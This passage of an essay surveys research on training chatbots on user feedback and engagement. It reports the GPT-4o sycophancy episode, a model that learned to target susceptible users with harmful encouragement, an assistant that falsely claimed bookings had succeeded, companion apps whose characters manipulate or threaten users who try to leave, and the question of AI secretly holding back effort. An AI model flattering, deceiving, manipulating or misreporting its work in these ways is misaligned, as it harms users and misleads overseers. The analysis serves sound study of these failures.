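An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. The frank answer wins by 6.4 to 5.8 if the ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 7 to 5.5 if they count for half.

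The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be only part of the explanation, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had used as a reward.

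OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases and give more weight to hands-on testing, and it committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target but harder to measure. If a company estimates it from who keeps using the product, the company is measuring retention again.

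### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta published a more precise experiment on a similar target, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the heart reactions people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later.

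They trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
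| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The helpfulness score is also a proxy that another model estimates from paid raters' judgements, so a 16% drop does not mean that users got 16% less help.

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye too often. In one example, a user greeted it and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, it said goodbye turn after turn to someone typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Sony AI similarly combined penalties to stop its racing program from shoving other cars.

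### What people reward in a conversation

Real improvements also raise ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The researchers had used the earlier ratings to train two versions of a small language model, one on everyone's ratings together and one that also adapted to each person. Without knowing which was which, participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a model given only a written description of them.

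People gave the versions trained on ratings 4 to 6 points more out of 100 than the original. Adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Another language model scored the answers for several traits. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and estimates how much each trait contributed to the higher ratings.

| Trait | Increase after training (1–10 scale) | Rating points per point of the trait | Estimated contribution |
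|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 points |
| Acting like a friend | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 points |

These are rough estimates from correlations, but they suggest that people rewarded useful detail more than flattery. Training on the ratings increased both. A developer who looked only at the total would see an improvement but could not tell how much of it was flattery. Bungie had a similar problem when its playtesters rated tougher enemies as more intelligent.

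The experiment took less than an hour on average, so it cannot show whether the flattery did any harm. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which talking to agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The same people rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the models again.

Removing feedback from training might not remove sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that some researchers have found sycophancy in models before any training on feedback, although another test did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage.

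### Singling out susceptible users

Sycophancy can make a model worse for everyone, but a model that can tell different kinds of users apart can also mistreat a few of them while treating the rest well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this selective mistreatment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with other language models playing the users.

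They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the results. They used four settings:

- **Therapy:** users wanted support for harmful habits, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim success.
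- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, but every simulated user in this first experiment rewarded them. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that most users preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

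Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 980 give a thumbs-up to honest advice and 20 give one to encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice gets 980 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that tells the two groups apart can get all 1,000.

This harm is hard to find because only one conversation in 50 goes wrong. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training. Dividing users into groups, as Activision divides players by skill, helps only if developers know which groups to look at.

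Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but it instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

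The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They also concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward harmful answers, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how many do or how easily a model could recognize them.

The more recent work by Kirk and colleagues, which repeated their experiment with simulated versions of the participants, gives another reason for caution. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order overall, but after holding their own conversations they picked the real person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Simulations may therefore be a reasonable guide to what people reward on average but a poor one to individuals, on whom targeted manipulation depends. The two experiments with real people,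 at Meta and in *PRISM-X*, found excessive goodbyes and more flattery, which are much milder problems.

### Companions that discourage people from leaving

Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot end conversations too soon. A company that earns more when people stay longer has an incentive to prolong conversations. Companion apps offer characters to talk to as friends or romantic partners, and most make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases.

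De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when someone says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

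The comparison with Flourish shows that a companion does not have to respond this way, but it does not prove that the other companies trained their characters to keep people talking. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, so a character may be clingy because a user wrote it that way.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

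| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| The user has not answered a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
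| The character needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. People stayed mainly because they were curious, or because they were annoyed and wanted to object. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people were also polite, including one who offered to talk again later, perhaps after eight in the evening.

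A company that watched for people quitting might drop the replies in which the character grabs the user's arm or acts needy. It would have no such reason to drop the hint that the character has one more thing to say, which kept people longest without making them any more likely to say they would quit. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, that reply made them more curious but did not raise their expected enjoyment. However, these were brief chats with a stranger, and the people who rated their intention to quit had only imagined using the app.

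In longer relationships, AI companions can pressure users to stay. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited on social media and contacted people who had posted about their experiences, so the study shows that companions can behave this way but not how often they do.

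*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

General-purpose assistants show some of the same habits. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for flattery, tactics that prolong a conversation, claims to have human feelings and other behaviour that could encourage dependence. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, had the lowest violation rate, 13.8%. Grok-3, which the same company released 19 months earlier, had the highest, 67.3%. The rate for the three Claude Opus models tested fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% during 2026, and the rate for the openly available DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed around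 60%.

The researchers chose messages that had led older models to break the rules, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations. Some of the rules concern small things, such as a chatbot saying "we" as if it were human. But the change in Grok suggests developers can reduce rule-breaking considerably, and the most capable models were not always the best behaved.

### When behaviour misleads about what people want

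A company could choose the wrong target even if it cared only about its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping someone would take the chips away.

Their model gives each person two sets of preferences. One is impulsive and reaches for the next item whenever it is tempting. The other is thoughtful and weighs the item against other ways to spend the time. The researchers count only the thoughtful preferences as what the person really wants. They then derive two formulas:

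average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Here *q* is the chance, after each item, that the person still wants more, and *p* is the chance that an item is tempting enough to keep them there regardless. An item has value *v*, and *W* is the value of spending that time elsewhere. The first part of each formula covers the time when the person wants to be there, and the second covers the time when they would rather have left.

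Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and that a chatbot's replies are the items.

| Version of the chatbot | *q* | *p* | Average session | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 replies | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0 | 8 replies | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 replies | 2 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 replies | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | None | 0 |

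The second and third versions produce equally long sessions, but one is four times as good for the user. A company that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it can change only how tempting the replies are, it will get the longest sessions by making them so tempting that the user gets no net benefit. If the replies become any more tempting, the user gives up the chatbot completely, even though session length had risen steadily until then.

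This last step assumes that people can predict whether a visit will be worthwhile. Someone who overestimates the benefit could keep returning to a chatbot that leaves them worse off. More tempting replies may also be more valuable, in which case session length and benefit can both rise for a while before they diverge.

Retention-based matchmaking has the same problem, because it counts it as a success when a player stays for one more match to avoid ending on a defeat. To tell the two cases apart, a company needs other information, such as whether people are glad afterwards that they stayed. The companion users who kept typing had already provided such information by saying they wanted to leave.

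### Tutors that help now and learning that lasts

With a tutor, developers have a better measure than ratings or time, because they can test what the student has learned. But the test comes later, so until then the program has to act on another measure.

Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, trace this problem back to the teaching programs of the 1970s. Such a program might slow down by 20% whenever a student got fewer than 70% of answers right, without identifying why the answers were wrong. Tripathi and Kapralos place the *Left 4 Dead* Director in the same history because it adapts quickly with little understanding of the person. They conclude that difficulty adjustment of this kind "optimizes engagement more than learning".

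For example, such a program can't distinguish between two students who each get 60% of a set of equations right. One may be making careless slips, while the other believes that a number keeps its sign when it moves across the equals sign. Easier equations would raise both scores, but the second student would still have the wrong idea. A tutor based on a language model can find that mistake by reading the student's work. It can also give the student the answer. Many students would like that, but they would learn little from it.

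Some tutoring programs of the 1980s and 1990s already looked for the causes of mistakes. They used a student's right and wrong answers to estimate how likely the student was to have mastered each skill. Tripathi and Kapralos conclude that programs that reason about why students go wrong can produce substantially better results. Experts had to spend months preparing each new subject for these programs, but language models remove much of that work.

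Developers still have to choose a target. A tutor trained with reinforcement learning will raise whatever measure its developers reward, and if that measure is quick success on exercises, students' scores can rise without any improvement in their understanding. Reviews of AI in education have found mixed learning gains, according to the same chapter, and little evidence exists yet on the long-term results of training games that use AI. Developers cannot ignore engagement either, because students learn nothing from a tutor they do not use.

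To measure how much the training objective matters, researchers could give students one of two versions of the same tutor, one trained on student ratings and the other on students' later results, and test all the students without help a month later. If students rated one version higher but did worse on the test after using it, that would be clear evidence that the problem seen with ChatGPT also affects teaching.

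### Where the comparison with games fails

A player who starts a difficult game has asked for obstacles, but someone who asks an assistant to check a contract wants none and isn't competing with the assistant. West improved his snooker game by adding errors to the computer's shots. Adding errors to an assistant's work would make the assistant worse. If an assistant holds back effort without saying so, the user may rely on poor work, believing it is the best available.

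A tutor is the closest thing to an exception, because giving a hint instead of the answer can help a student learn. But a tutor can do this openly, by telling the student that it is holding back the answer so they can try first, and offering the full solution afterwards. In the experiments with an imaginary adaptive AI, players became more absorbed when they were told about it, so openness need not spoil the experience.

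Games also have fixed rules and a clear end. Bungie could watch people play for an hour and see most of what mattered, including when they wanted to go home. An assistant's developers cannot watch someone make a decision at work or argue with a partner because of advice they received weeks earlier. The purpose of a conversation with an assistant can also change. Huang and colleagues cite a lawsuit over a teenager who began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A badly balanced game normally just spoils a player's evening, so studios can release a change and see how people respond. Companies that make assistants have less room to experiment this way.

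The comparison becomes closer again when a program is far better than people at everything. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) imagine what games such machines might play with humans, based on the games that adults play with children, experts with beginners and people with animals. Some of these games are friendly, but others, such as hunting, would be disastrous for humans in the animal's place.

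In the friendly games, the stronger side usually holds back. An adult may lose at noughts and crosses on purpose to keep a child interested, and an expert at Go lets a weaker player start with extra stones. Isaksen and colleagues expect that a friendly machine would also play at a suitable level, aiming to entertain its opponent rather than to win. They do not ask whether it should admit to holding back, but their two examples differ on this point. Both Go players can see the extra stones, and a beginner who wins with them has really won the game they agreed to play. The child wins only because the adult let her, and she may feel patronized when she finds out.

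Adults who secretly let a child win can excuse the deception because the child will grow up and play them as an equal. People facing a much more capable machine could not expect to catch up, so any close game would depend on how much the machine held back. If the handicap were open, they could choose how much help to accept and would know how much of a win was due to their own play.

The researchers also imagine machines that use games to lead people towards healthier lives. They think people might welcome this at first, but warn that we could become unable to tell our own values from those that "our AI companions want us to have". We could not then use people's ratings to check whether the machine was serving them well, because the machine would have shaped the preferences behind the ratings.
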